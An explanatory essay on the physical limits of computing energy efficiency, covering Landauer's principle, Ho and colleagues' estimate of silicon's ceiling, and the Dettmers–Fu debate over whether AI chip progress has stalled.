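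kT ln 2 ≈ (1.38×10⁻²³ J/K) × (300 K) × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²¹ J

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two different starting values lead to the same result. But under the laws that govern individual atoms, the exact final state of every atom is in principle enough to work out the exact starting state. The information about the bit's old value must therefore end up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

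A box containing a single gas molecule shows where the number comes from. A partition divides the box in half, and the bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half. One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, so squeezing it from the full volume V to V/2 takes

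work = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The molecule's temperature hasn't changed, so it has no more energy than before, and all of this work leaves the box as heat.

Ordinary arithmetic discards information. Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* gives the example of 3 + 5 = 8, where a conventional computer keeps the 8 and discards the 3 and the 5. You can't tell from the 8 alone whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. Two random 4-bit numbers contain 8 bits of information and their sum contains about 4.7, so each addition loses 3.3 bits and must release at least 9.4×10⁻²¹ J. This limits a conventional computer to about 10²⁰ additions per joule. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run backwards, could avoid releasing even this much energy.

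Physicists have tested Landauer's principle on several kinds of memory. In 2012 a team in Lyon used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in water, with two resting places representing 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the two, nudged the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat released from the bead's motion. The average heat fell as they erased the bit more slowly, levelling off at kT ln 2. Later experimenters erased bits stored in tiny magnets of the kind used in magnetic storage, and their result was within two standard deviations of the limit. In 2018 another group extended the test to a quantum memory, a crystal of magnetic molecules.

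Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as this saves. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches for an estimated five times the Landauer limit at about 4 kelvin (−269°C), where the limit is some 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator releases at least 72 joules into a warm room for every joule it removes at 4 kelvin, which cancels the advantage exactly, and real refrigerators release much more.

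### Why a reliable switch needs ten to a hundred times more

An energy barrier of only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, can't store a bit. Heat carries a particle over a barrier of height E with probability e^(−E/kT), which is about one half at that height. Each additional kT ln 2 halves the probability, so a barrier n times as high as the limit fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is about one failure in a thousand tries at ten times the limit, and about one in 10³⁰ at a hundred times.

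The H100 has 8×10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. If each transistor has one chance of an error per cycle, the chip has about 1.5×10²⁰ chances per second. An energy barrier 67 times the Landauer limit would still allow about one error per second. Reducing that to one error in five years requires a barrier 94 times the limit, or 2.7×10⁻¹⁹ J. This calculation is crude, but a better one would not change the result much, because the required barrier depends only on the logarithm of the error rate.

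A chip could in principle use weaker switches and correct their errors, and the thermodynamic minimum energy for the correction is small. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, removing errors that occur once in a thousand operations takes only about a hundredth of the Landauer limit per operation. But the correcting circuit is also made of switches and has to run all the time, so it uses energy too.

A CMOS circuit loses nearly all of its switching energy as heat. It charges a wire or a gate to represent a 1, then drains the charge to ground to represent a 0. According to SemiWiki, whatever controls a switch also loses energy, which can only raise the minimum. Today's transistors use far more energy than any of these minimums. Reilly and Lloyd put the energy of one logical operation in a "5 nm" transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ J, around 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

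### The estimate of Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu

Earlier estimates of silicon's limit mostly counted the energy that transistors use. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added the wires, which by 2004 already took about half of the power that a processor spent on switching. Their formula is

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch in each operation. Each switch also charges one wire, with average length L and capacitance C per metre, to the supply voltage V. Ho and colleagues chose 4-bit operations because they wanted an upper bound that would still be useful for AI.

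| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| N, switches (and wires) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2×10⁻¹¹ to 2×10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

**Switches.** The range for Q is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues give kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin as 4×10⁻²¹ J, which is the value of kT. The correct figure is 2.9×10⁻²¹ J, but their range is so wide that the error makes no practical difference.

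The lower value of N comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It contains 16 AND gates of 6 transistors each, 8 full adders of 28 and 4 half adders of 12, for a total of 368. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, since designers can usually merge some of the parts, and assume that a tenth of the transistors switch in each operation. For the upper value, they drop that saving and allow ten times as many transistors for control and other overhead.

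A tenfold overhead seems realistic, judging from the H100. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it can complete in a clock cycle. If a third of them are used for FP16 arithmetic, that is about 50,000 per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

**Wires.** A wire's capacitance per metre barely depends on its thickness, and it stayed at about 2×10⁻¹⁰ F/m in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold drop, which is generous because they expect better insulation to reduce it by a factor of four at most.

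To estimate L, they suppose that all of the H100's 700 watts go into charging wires. Each transistor that switches would then charge about 240 nm of wire, or five times a gate pitch of 48 nm. (They print the number of transistors as 8×10¹¹ at this step, ten times too many, but their answer follows from the correct 8×10¹⁰.) They apply the same factor of five to future transistors. The upper value, 190 nm, uses the gate pitch of 38 nm that the IRDS projected for 2037. The lower value, 12.5 nm, assumes a transistor 2.5 nm across, with a gate as long as a single repeating unit of the silicon crystal.

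**Voltage.** In theory, a CMOS circuit can work at 36 mV. But changing a transistor's current tenfold takes at least 60 mV, so at 36 mV it would carry only four times as much current when on as when off. Studies of real circuits, including a 16-bit multiplier, found that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 V. Below that, circuits become so slow that the extra energy leaked during each operation exceeds the energy saved by lowering the voltage. Other researchers think the practical minimum is 0.5 V, with 0.2 V needed to keep leakage down and another 0.3 V to get enough current.

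### The result

Taking the geometric midpoint of every range gives 5.2×10⁻¹⁷ J for the transistors and 5.5×10⁻¹⁷ J for the wires. With these energies combined, a chip could perform 9×10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and varied how strongly the values were correlated. This gives a lower average number of operations per joule, mainly because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total.

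Their central estimate is 4.7×10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 orders of magnitude. One standard deviation either side runs from about 9×10¹⁴ to 2.4×10¹⁶. (Their published range for the wires alone is another slip, since it uses V instead of V². The formula gives 2.4×10¹³ to 1.3×10¹⁹ operations per joule.)

A simple multiplier needs about 16 times as many transistors for 16-bit numbers as for 4-bit ones, because its size grows with the square of the number of bits. Dividing the 4-bit limit by 16 gives a limit of 2.9×10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches that limit.

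Two AI chips from 2026 show how much of this room is left. NVIDIA lists its Rubin chip at 4×10¹⁵ operations per second in FP16 and 3.5×10¹⁶ in FP4. AMD lists its MI455X, launched in July 2026, at 5×10¹⁵ in FP16 and 4.03×10¹⁶ in FP4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives a reported power of 2,300 watts for Rubin and a projected 1,700 watts for the MI455X, so the efficiencies below are approximate.

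| Chip | FP16 operations per joule | Room left in FP16 | FP4 operations per joule | Room left in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4×10¹² | 207× | none | none |
| Rubin (2026) | 1.7×10¹² | 170× | 1.5×10¹³ | 310× |
| MI455X (2026) | 2.9×10¹² | 100× | 2.4×10¹³ | 200× |

The H100 has no FP4 mode. The MI455X's energy efficiency could still improve about 100-fold in FP16 and 200-fold in FP4. These figures differ because the chip runs FP4 only 8 times as fast as FP16, while the conversion between the two formats assumes a factor of 16. The FP4 comparison is probably better, since Ho and colleagues modelled 4-bit arithmetic directly.

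### When chips would reach the limit, and what it would save

A 207-fold improvement is log₂ 207 ≈ 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that Koomey's law slowed after 2000, from a doubling every 1.5 years to one every 2.7 years. At the slower rate, chips would reach the limit around 2043, about 21 years after the H100 came out in 2022. One standard deviation either way gives 14 to 27 years, or 2036 to 2049.

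AI chips may be improving faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years, which would bring the date forward to about 2037. Both calculations assume a steady pace until the limit, but progress usually slows well before that point, so each date is best read as the earliest that silicon would reach the limit on that trend.

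For the effect on costs, take a training run of 10²⁷ FP16 operations. At the H100's efficiency it uses

10²⁷ / (1.4×10¹²) ≈ 7×10¹⁴ J ≈ 200 million kWh

which costs about $20 million at 10 cents per kWh. At silicon's limit the same run would use less than a million kWh and cost roughly $100,000. These figures cover only the processors, running at full speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, which would raise today's bill to about $50 million.

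Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and five years of electricity to run it cost about $3,000. If chips became very cheap, the price of computation would depend mainly on electricity, and the efficiency limit would matter much more.

In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues also estimate that a training run using as much energy as the whole world did in 2021, about 5×10²⁰ J, could perform about 10³⁵ FP16 operations at silicon's limit. That is roughly ten billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Nobody could pay for such a run, but the limit on efficiency still leaves room for far more computation than anyone has used.

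### How much depends on wires and voltage

Some of the model's values look too optimistic. A gate 0.5 nm long would not work as a switch, because electrons would tunnel through the barrier beneath it. Imec's roadmap shows density rising only 3.25-fold by 2038, even with stacked transistors. If wire lengths shrink in proportion to the distance between transistors, that increase would shorten them from 240 nm to about 133 nm.

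The table below shows the results of the same formula with more cautious values. The first three rows use 300 switches per operation, the midpoint value for Q, and today's capacitance per metre of wire.

| Case | Energy per FP4 operation | FP16 operations per joule | Gain over the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's wires at 0.7 V | 7.1×10⁻¹⁵ J | 9×10¹² | 6× |
| Wires of 2038 at 0.5 V | 2.0×10⁻¹⁵ J | 3×10¹³ | 22× |
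| Wires of 2038 at 0.2 V | 3.7×10⁻¹⁶ J | 1.7×10¹⁴ | 120× |
| Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.1×10⁻¹⁶ J | 2.9×10¹⁴ | 207× |

Most of the 200-fold gain therefore depends on lowering the voltage. In *What Landauer Limit?*, Snider lists four ways to reduce a conventional chip's power: lower its voltage, lower its capacitance, slow its clock, or turn off parts of the circuit. Slowing the clock helps mainly by making a lower voltage possible. At the same voltage, a slower clock doesn't save energy on each operation, because every operation still charges the same wires.

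A chip at 0.2 V would be much slower than one at 0.7 V, so its owner would need many more chips to do the same work. As long as a chip costs ten times as much as its electricity, the extra chips would cost more than the electricity they save. Nvidia seems to be favoring speed over efficiency. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia raised Rubin's power from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to outperform AMD. Commercial chips may therefore stay well below the physical limit on efficiency, at least until they get cheaper.

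Low voltage also makes leakage harder to ignore. Ho and colleagues leave it out because, by their figures, all 80 billion transistors of an H100-sized chip would together leak only about 0.01 watts with modern fin-shaped transistors. But keeping a chip fast at low voltage means lowering its threshold voltage too, and leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their argument holds only while the voltage stays high enough.

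In a dispute about the brain's efficiency, the writer Jacob Cannell argued that wires dominate energy use no matter how much energy the switches use, and that wires on current chips already lose about as little energy as they ever will. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply to Cannell. If he were right about chips, the first row of the table would be close to the ceiling, and nearly all of the remaining sixfold gain would come from leaner circuits. That seems too pessimistic, because stacking transistors shortens the wires and lower voltages are physically possible, though slow. But the estimate is much more likely to be wrong about wires than about the Landauer limit, which hardly affects the result.

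### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is memory. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuit because they want an upper bound. In their survey of current hardware, an FP16 operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules. The H100 as a whole uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, so only about a fifth of that energy would go to arithmetic.

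Fetching one 4-bit number from memory with today's technology would take as much energy as 94,000 operations at silicon's limit. A chip could approach the limit only if it used each number tens of thousands of times before fetching another, or if fetching also took less energy. AI programs reuse numbers many times when they multiply large grids of them, but not always that many. The limit therefore applies to arithmetic alone, and a complete computer would do less computing per unit of energy.

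The 4-bit multiplier is also a simplification. AI chips usually add the products of 4-bit numbers in a longer format so that rounding errors don't accumulate, and those additions need larger circuits than the model includes.

Ho and colleagues define a CMOS processor narrowly, as one that is digital, represents information with electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic, and does not recover its switching energy. They also exclude engineered nanomaterials, by which they mean things like carbon nanotube wires, though their formal definition covers any material with a dimension below 100 nm and would rule out the silicon fins in the H100. Dropping any of these conditions could raise the limit while still using silicon. For example, an analogue chip could do a multiplication with a single device instead of hundreds of transistors, with some loss of precision, and a chip that computes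 inside its memory would avoid most of the fetching of data.

The 200-fold figure depends most on the condition that computing is irreversible. A circuit that charges and drains its wires gradually can recover some of the energy, and nothing in physics forbids doing this with silicon transistors. Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* describes one of the other proposals for getting around Landauer's limit, the physicist James Crutchfield's "momentum computing." The 200-fold figure is therefore a limit on the present way of building silicon chips, and calling it "silicon's maximum" is imprecise.

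Recovering energy takes time, however, and so does any operation close to the Landauer limit. *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, a preprint of August 2026, models the trade-off between speed and energy for a projected stacked AI chip with features below "2 nm". Running faster wastes more energy in moving charge, while running slower gives transistors more time to leak. In the model, the most efficient clock speed is 2.36 GHz. AMD lists a peak of 2.4 GHz for the MI455X, so if the model is roughly right, chips of this kind would gain little efficiency from a different clock speed.

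### Limits that apply to any material

Silicon's ceiling is far below what physics allows. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would permit about 10²⁰ 4-bit additions per joule even in a computer that discards its inputs, some 20,000 times the central estimate for silicon. An October 2026 analysis by MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), puts the energy use of today's chips a little under six orders of magnitude above the Landauer minimum, and finds that computing is closer to a fundamental limit in energy than in any other respect.

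Speed has a limit of its own. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can perform at most

2E/πħ

operations per second. This comes to 6×10³³ per second for each joule. The joule here is energy that the computer contains and may keep, so the figure can't be compared directly with operations per joule of electricity. A switch with 1.7×10⁻¹⁹ J, the midpoint value for Q, could flip in about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). One clock cycle of the H100 lasts more than half a million times as long.

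The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres, that is about 2.6×10⁴² bits. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, or 2.3×10¹² bits.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd combined such limits in the "ultimate laptop", an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all of its mass were available as energy, it could perform about 5×10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, but it would have to run at hundreds of millions of degrees. If it were compressed into a black hole, it would be just as fast but would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A 1,700-watt chip at the estimated limit for silicon would perform 5×10¹⁷ FP16 operations per second, about 33 orders of magnitude fewer than Lloyd's laptop.

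## Have AI chips already stopped improving?

AI chips are still improving. The chips companies bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those they bought in 2024. But each new generation uses more silicon, more electricity and shorter number formats, and number formats can't get much shorter. Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI thinks the meaningful improvements are already over.

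### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that people who predict artificial general intelligence (AGI) treat computing as an abstract idea and ignore the hardware. He defines AGI as AI that can do everything humans can, including physical work. He knows the hardware well from years of work on methods for running AI models with fewer bits per number. He does think AI is useful, and a month later he wrote that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

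The part of his argument about chips goes roughly like this:

1. Moving data costs more than doing arithmetic on it, and the gap widens as transistors shrink.
2. GPUs reached their peak in performance per cost around 2018.
3. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as 16-bit numbers, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small grids of numbers), high-bandwidth memory, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
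4. Better ways of combining chips into racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply that growth, and without them costs grow exponentially, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling.

Scaling here means training larger models with more data and computing power. Dettmers adds that a superintelligent AI could not keep the trend going by designing better GPUs, because little is left to improve except memory and ways to package several chips together.

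### Why a chip waits for its data

Processors keep the data they need soonest in caches, small memories on the chip. Dettmers points out that a large cache is slower than a small one made with the same technology, because signals have to travel further. He says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay in a bare wire, whose resistance and capacitance both grow with length. But designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length, and the energy is proportional to length even without them.

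The first premise holds even without the square. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a single bit from a separate memory chip takes about 30 times as much energy as a whole 16-bit operation. Fetching also takes time, and the roofline model is a standard way to work out how much.

The model depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory. If a chip can do at most P operations per second and fetch B bytes per second, a program with arithmetic intensity I runs at no more than

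min(P, B × I)

operations per second. On a graph, this limit rises with I and then goes flat at P, like the outline of a roof. The corner is at I = P/B. For the H100 in FP16, it is

(9.9×10¹⁴) / (3.35×10¹²) ≈ 295 operations per byte

Programs to the left of the corner leave some arithmetic circuits idle, so adding more would not speed up these programs.

Training is usually limited by how fast the chip computes rather than how fast it moves data. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about 2n³ operations but only requires moving 3n² numbers, two grids in and one out. In FP16, each number takes two bytes, so the chip does n/3 operations per byte moved. For n = 4,096 that is 1,365 operations per byte, more than four times what the H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

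Generating text is very different. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and it uses each one for just one multiplication and one addition. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters in FP8 runs on one of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which can fetch 22 terabytes per second and do 1.75×10¹⁶ FP8 operations per second:

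reading: 10¹¹ / (2.2×10¹³) ≈ 4.5 milliseconds

arithmetic: (2×10¹¹) / (1.75×10¹⁶) ≈ 0.011 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99.7% of the time. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, says in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, an interview transcribed by StationLM, that the reading time is a lower bound on how long a model takes to respond.

The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everybody's next token. In this example, arithmetic and reading would take equally long with about 400 users. But the chip also stores a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, which it must read for every new token and can't share between users. If each record takes up 1 gigabyte, Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory can hold the model and 188 conversations. Reading all of that takes 13.1 milliseconds and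 the arithmetic takes 2.1, so the arithmetic circuits are busy 16% of the time, even with perfect software.

NVIDIA agrees with Dettmers on this point and describes text generation as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". But he goes too far when he writes that a chip with 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations per second) would be easy to make but impossible to supply with data. At Rubin's FP4 efficiency, such a chip would draw more than 600 kilowatts.

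### Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered the same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the AI cloud company Together AI, whose *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Fu calculated that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of the operations their chips could have performed, and that inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10%. He thinks engineers can recover much of this unused capacity by designing software and hardware together and by training in FP4.

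Fu also called models a lagging indicator, because the ones people were using in December 2025 had been trained on older chips. Sales figures from Epoch AI make this plausible. Blackwell, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, accounted for 20% of spending on AI chips at the end of 2024 and 60% by the second quarter of 2025. Companies then had to install the chips, train models on them and release those models.

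His point about unused capacity is weaker as an answer to Dettmers. Raising the use of capacity from 20% to 100% would increase output fivefold, but nobody gets close to 100%. A more realistic 40% would double the output of existing chips. That gain would be valuable, but engineers can make it only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. Much of the idle time in inference also comes from the memory bottleneck, though better software can help, for example by compressing the KV cache or by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass.

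The two debated in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck. Dettmers emphasised the von Neumann bottleneck, the limit on performance that comes from keeping memory separate from the processor, and Fu emphasised unused capacity. They were much closer on what AI could already do. Fu said agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on these chips, which are among the harder programs to write. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind.

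### Where the gains from the A100 to Rubin came from

When Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026, it advertised 50 petaflops (5×10¹⁶ operations per second) in FP4, compared with 10 for Blackwell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Tom's Hardware notes that the 50 is a "sparse" figure, which assumes the chip can skip part of the work. Nvidia lists 35 petaflops for training. In FP16, Rubin does 4 petaflops and Blackwell about 2.5. Rubin is therefore 5, 3.5 or 1.6 times as fast as its predecessor, depending on the figure used.

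The table covers a longer period by comparing Rubin with the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020. It uses the 80-gigabyte version of the A100 and the reported power of 2,300 watts for Rubin. Rubin's area is an estimate based on its two main pieces of silicon, each about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | A100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
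| FP16 operations per second | 3.1×10¹⁴ | 9.9×10¹⁴ | 4×10¹⁵ | 13× |
| FP8 operations per second | none | 2.0×10¹⁵ | 1.75×10¹⁶ | |
| FP4 operations per second | none | none | 3.5×10¹⁶ | |
| Silicon area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² | about 1,700 mm² | 2.1× |
| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion | 336 billion | 6.2× |
| Power | 400 W | 700 W | 2,300 W | 5.8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 11× |

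From the A100 in FP16 to Rubin in FP4, peak speed rose 112-fold. Four factors multiply to give that number:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number format, from FP16 to FP4 | 8.8× |
| More transistors per unit of area | 3.0× |
| More FP16 operations per transistor each second | 2.1× |
| More silicon | 2.1× |

The shorter format is by far the largest factor, which is good evidence for Dettmers's third premise. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Dettmers found in his research that 4-bit formats are close to the best compromise, and he expects anything beyond them to trade off speed against memory. Rubin stays at 4 bits and gets from 35 to 50 petaflops with hardware that can drop two of every four numbers in parts of a calculation, another trick that can at most double the speed.

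The rest of the list fits less well. Nvidia's P100 already had fast 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and the V100 added tensor cores in 2017, so half of the gains that Dettmers places after the 2018 peak came before it. High-bandwidth memory wasn't a one-off gain, since its bandwidth has grown 11-fold since the A100. It grew 2.8-fold from Blackwell to Rubin, partly because the newest version has an interface twice as wide. Denser transistors and better circuits, which aren't on the list, together account for another factor of six.

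Most of the improvement in energy efficiency also came from shorter formats. In FP16, Rubin performs 2.2 times as many operations per joule as the A100, which is six years older, but only 1.2 times as many as the H100. AMD's MI455X performs 3.7 times as many as the A100. These figures somewhat understate Rubin's progress, because Nvidia devoted more of the chip to the short formats that AI companies now use. Rubin runs FP8 more than four times as fast as FP16, compared with twice as fast on the H100. In FP8, Rubin performs 2.7 times as many operations per joule as the H100, an improvement of about 28% a year without a change of format.

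**The memory gap.** Memory bandwidth grew 11-fold, almost as much as FP16 speed, so a chip that used only FP16 would be nearly as well supplied with data as before. In shorter formats, computing speed has grown faster than bandwidth. To run at full speed in its fastest format, the A100 had to do about 300 operations on each number it fetched. The H100 needs about 590 and Rubin about 800. Dettmers is right that the gap has widened, but most of the change came between 2020 and 2022.

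It may even have reversed in the past year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Both totals include the growth in the number of chips, so the ratio between them is the relevant measure. Each unit of 8-bit computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent capacity as it had a year earlier.

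**Racks.** Rubin also gives some support to the fourth premise, that improvements at the level of racks and data centres will run out. Nvidia sells it in racks of 72, with power supplies that smooth out swings in demand. Nvidia says this cuts average power by about 10% compared with its earlier smoothing methods, and that running the chips at efficient settings can fit up to 40% more of them into the same power budget. Operators can't repeat savings like these many times. The next version, Rubin Ultra, should reach about 100 petaflops in FP4 in 2027 by using four large pieces of silicon instead of two, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. Doubling the speed by doubling the silicon is close to what Dettmers predicted when he wrote that only better memory and packaging were left. It is still unknown whether the other improvements will stop by 2027.

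### Performance per dollar and per watt

AI chips' performance per dollar was still rising at the end of 2025, so the claim that GPUs peaked on this measure around 2018 is wrong. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years.

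Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. Under this measure, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. The 49% therefore mostly excludes gains from the switch to shorter formats that Dettmers had in mind.

Epoch AI found that the GB300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Part of that gain came before 2018, because the V100's tensor cores made 16-bit arithmetic about six times as fast. Even if the V100 had cost no more than the P100, cost-effectiveness would still have improved sixfold after it.

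Progress looks slower for Nvidia's own chips since the A100. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 offers 3.6 times the A100's performance per dollar, which means a doubling about every 2.7 years. About a third of the GB300's measured performance comes from a speed-up that applies only to FP4. In FP16, the gain over the A100 is about 2.4-fold in five years. Someone who trains models in FP16 on Nvidia chips has good reason to think progress has slowed, but not that it has stopped.

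The gains also come in bursts. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most customers were still buying the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. Dettmers's claim would have looked much more plausible in summer 2024 than when he published it.

Epoch AI's measure has several weaknesses as a test of whether chips are reaching physical limits. It uses peak speeds, which real programs don't reach, and it leaves out electricity. It also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e is 2.5 times as cost-effective as the GB300 by this measure, partly because Epoch AI uses what Google pays to have the TPU made but a price for the GB300 that includes Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margins, performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress. The series ends in 2025, before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

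Performance per chip shows no slowdown. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year. New number formats and tensor cores added to that. From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.6 years, though Rubin uses twice the silicon and almost six times the power.

Dettmers's case is strongest on energy efficiency. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured in 2024, chips would have become 7.5 times as efficient in the six years after the A100. In FP16, Rubin is only 2.2 times as efficient as the A100, and the MI455X is 3.7 times as efficient. In FP8, Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, compared with 3.8 times at Epoch's rate. That FP8 gain is a doubling every 2.8 years, almost exactly the slower pace that Ho and colleagues used to estimate when silicon would reach its energy limit.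 NVIDIA advertises that Rubin does up to 10 times as much agent work per unit of energy as Blackwell, but that is a best case for a whole system and includes gains from memory and software.

### Koomey's count of transistors

Jonathan Koomey, of Koomey's law, has been building a database of processors with colleagues at MIT, and presented the first results in October 2026. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) plots the average number of transistors on a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, for every year from 1975 to 2025. The average has fallen behind a doubling every two years, and Koomey concludes that "Moore's law is definitely slowing."

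The graph averages over many CPU models instead of following the largest. A CPU maker may choose a smaller chip because customers don't need a bigger one, so part of the shortfall could have a commercial cause. AI chips have kept closer to Moore's law. From the A100 to Rubin, the number of transistors doubled every 2.3 years. But Rubin has two large pieces of silicon where the A100 had one, and transistors per unit of area doubled only every 3.8 years.

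So Dettmers is right that smaller transistors no longer improve chips as fast as they used to. Koomey accepts the slowdown but doesn't draw the same conclusion. He sees room for gains in even smaller switches and at what he calls the top of the computing stack, which includes software, algorithms and hardware design. He thinks companies will have to change how they are organised and how they make money, as well as their technology, to get those gains.

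### How much scaling depends on better chips

Dettmers's last premise is that better GPUs used to hold down the cost of scaling. In his account, AI companies once made steady progress with roughly linear increases in cost, and only now need exponential ones.

The cost of training has in fact grown exponentially for years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold. This implies that hardware has provided about 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year. If chips had stopped improving and spending had grown at the same rate, training compute would have doubled every 6.6 months instead of every 5.2.

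Better hardware has also been a minor cause of falling AI prices for users. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better chips, better algorithms and competition together cut the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Hardware that improves by 49% a year would account for between a sixth and a quarter of that fall, measured on a logarithmic scale.

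The first of Dettmers's "maybe one, maybe two" years ended this month, and AI kept advancing throughout it. The second runs until December 2027. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but Dettmers's concern about cost is reasonable whether or not chips keep improving. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend $150 billion on one four years from now.

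## Does a limit on each chip limit the total computing power available?

A limit on each chip would slow the growth of total computing power but would not cap it, because companies can buy more chips and run them for longer. The number of operations in a training run is a product:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed in use × running time

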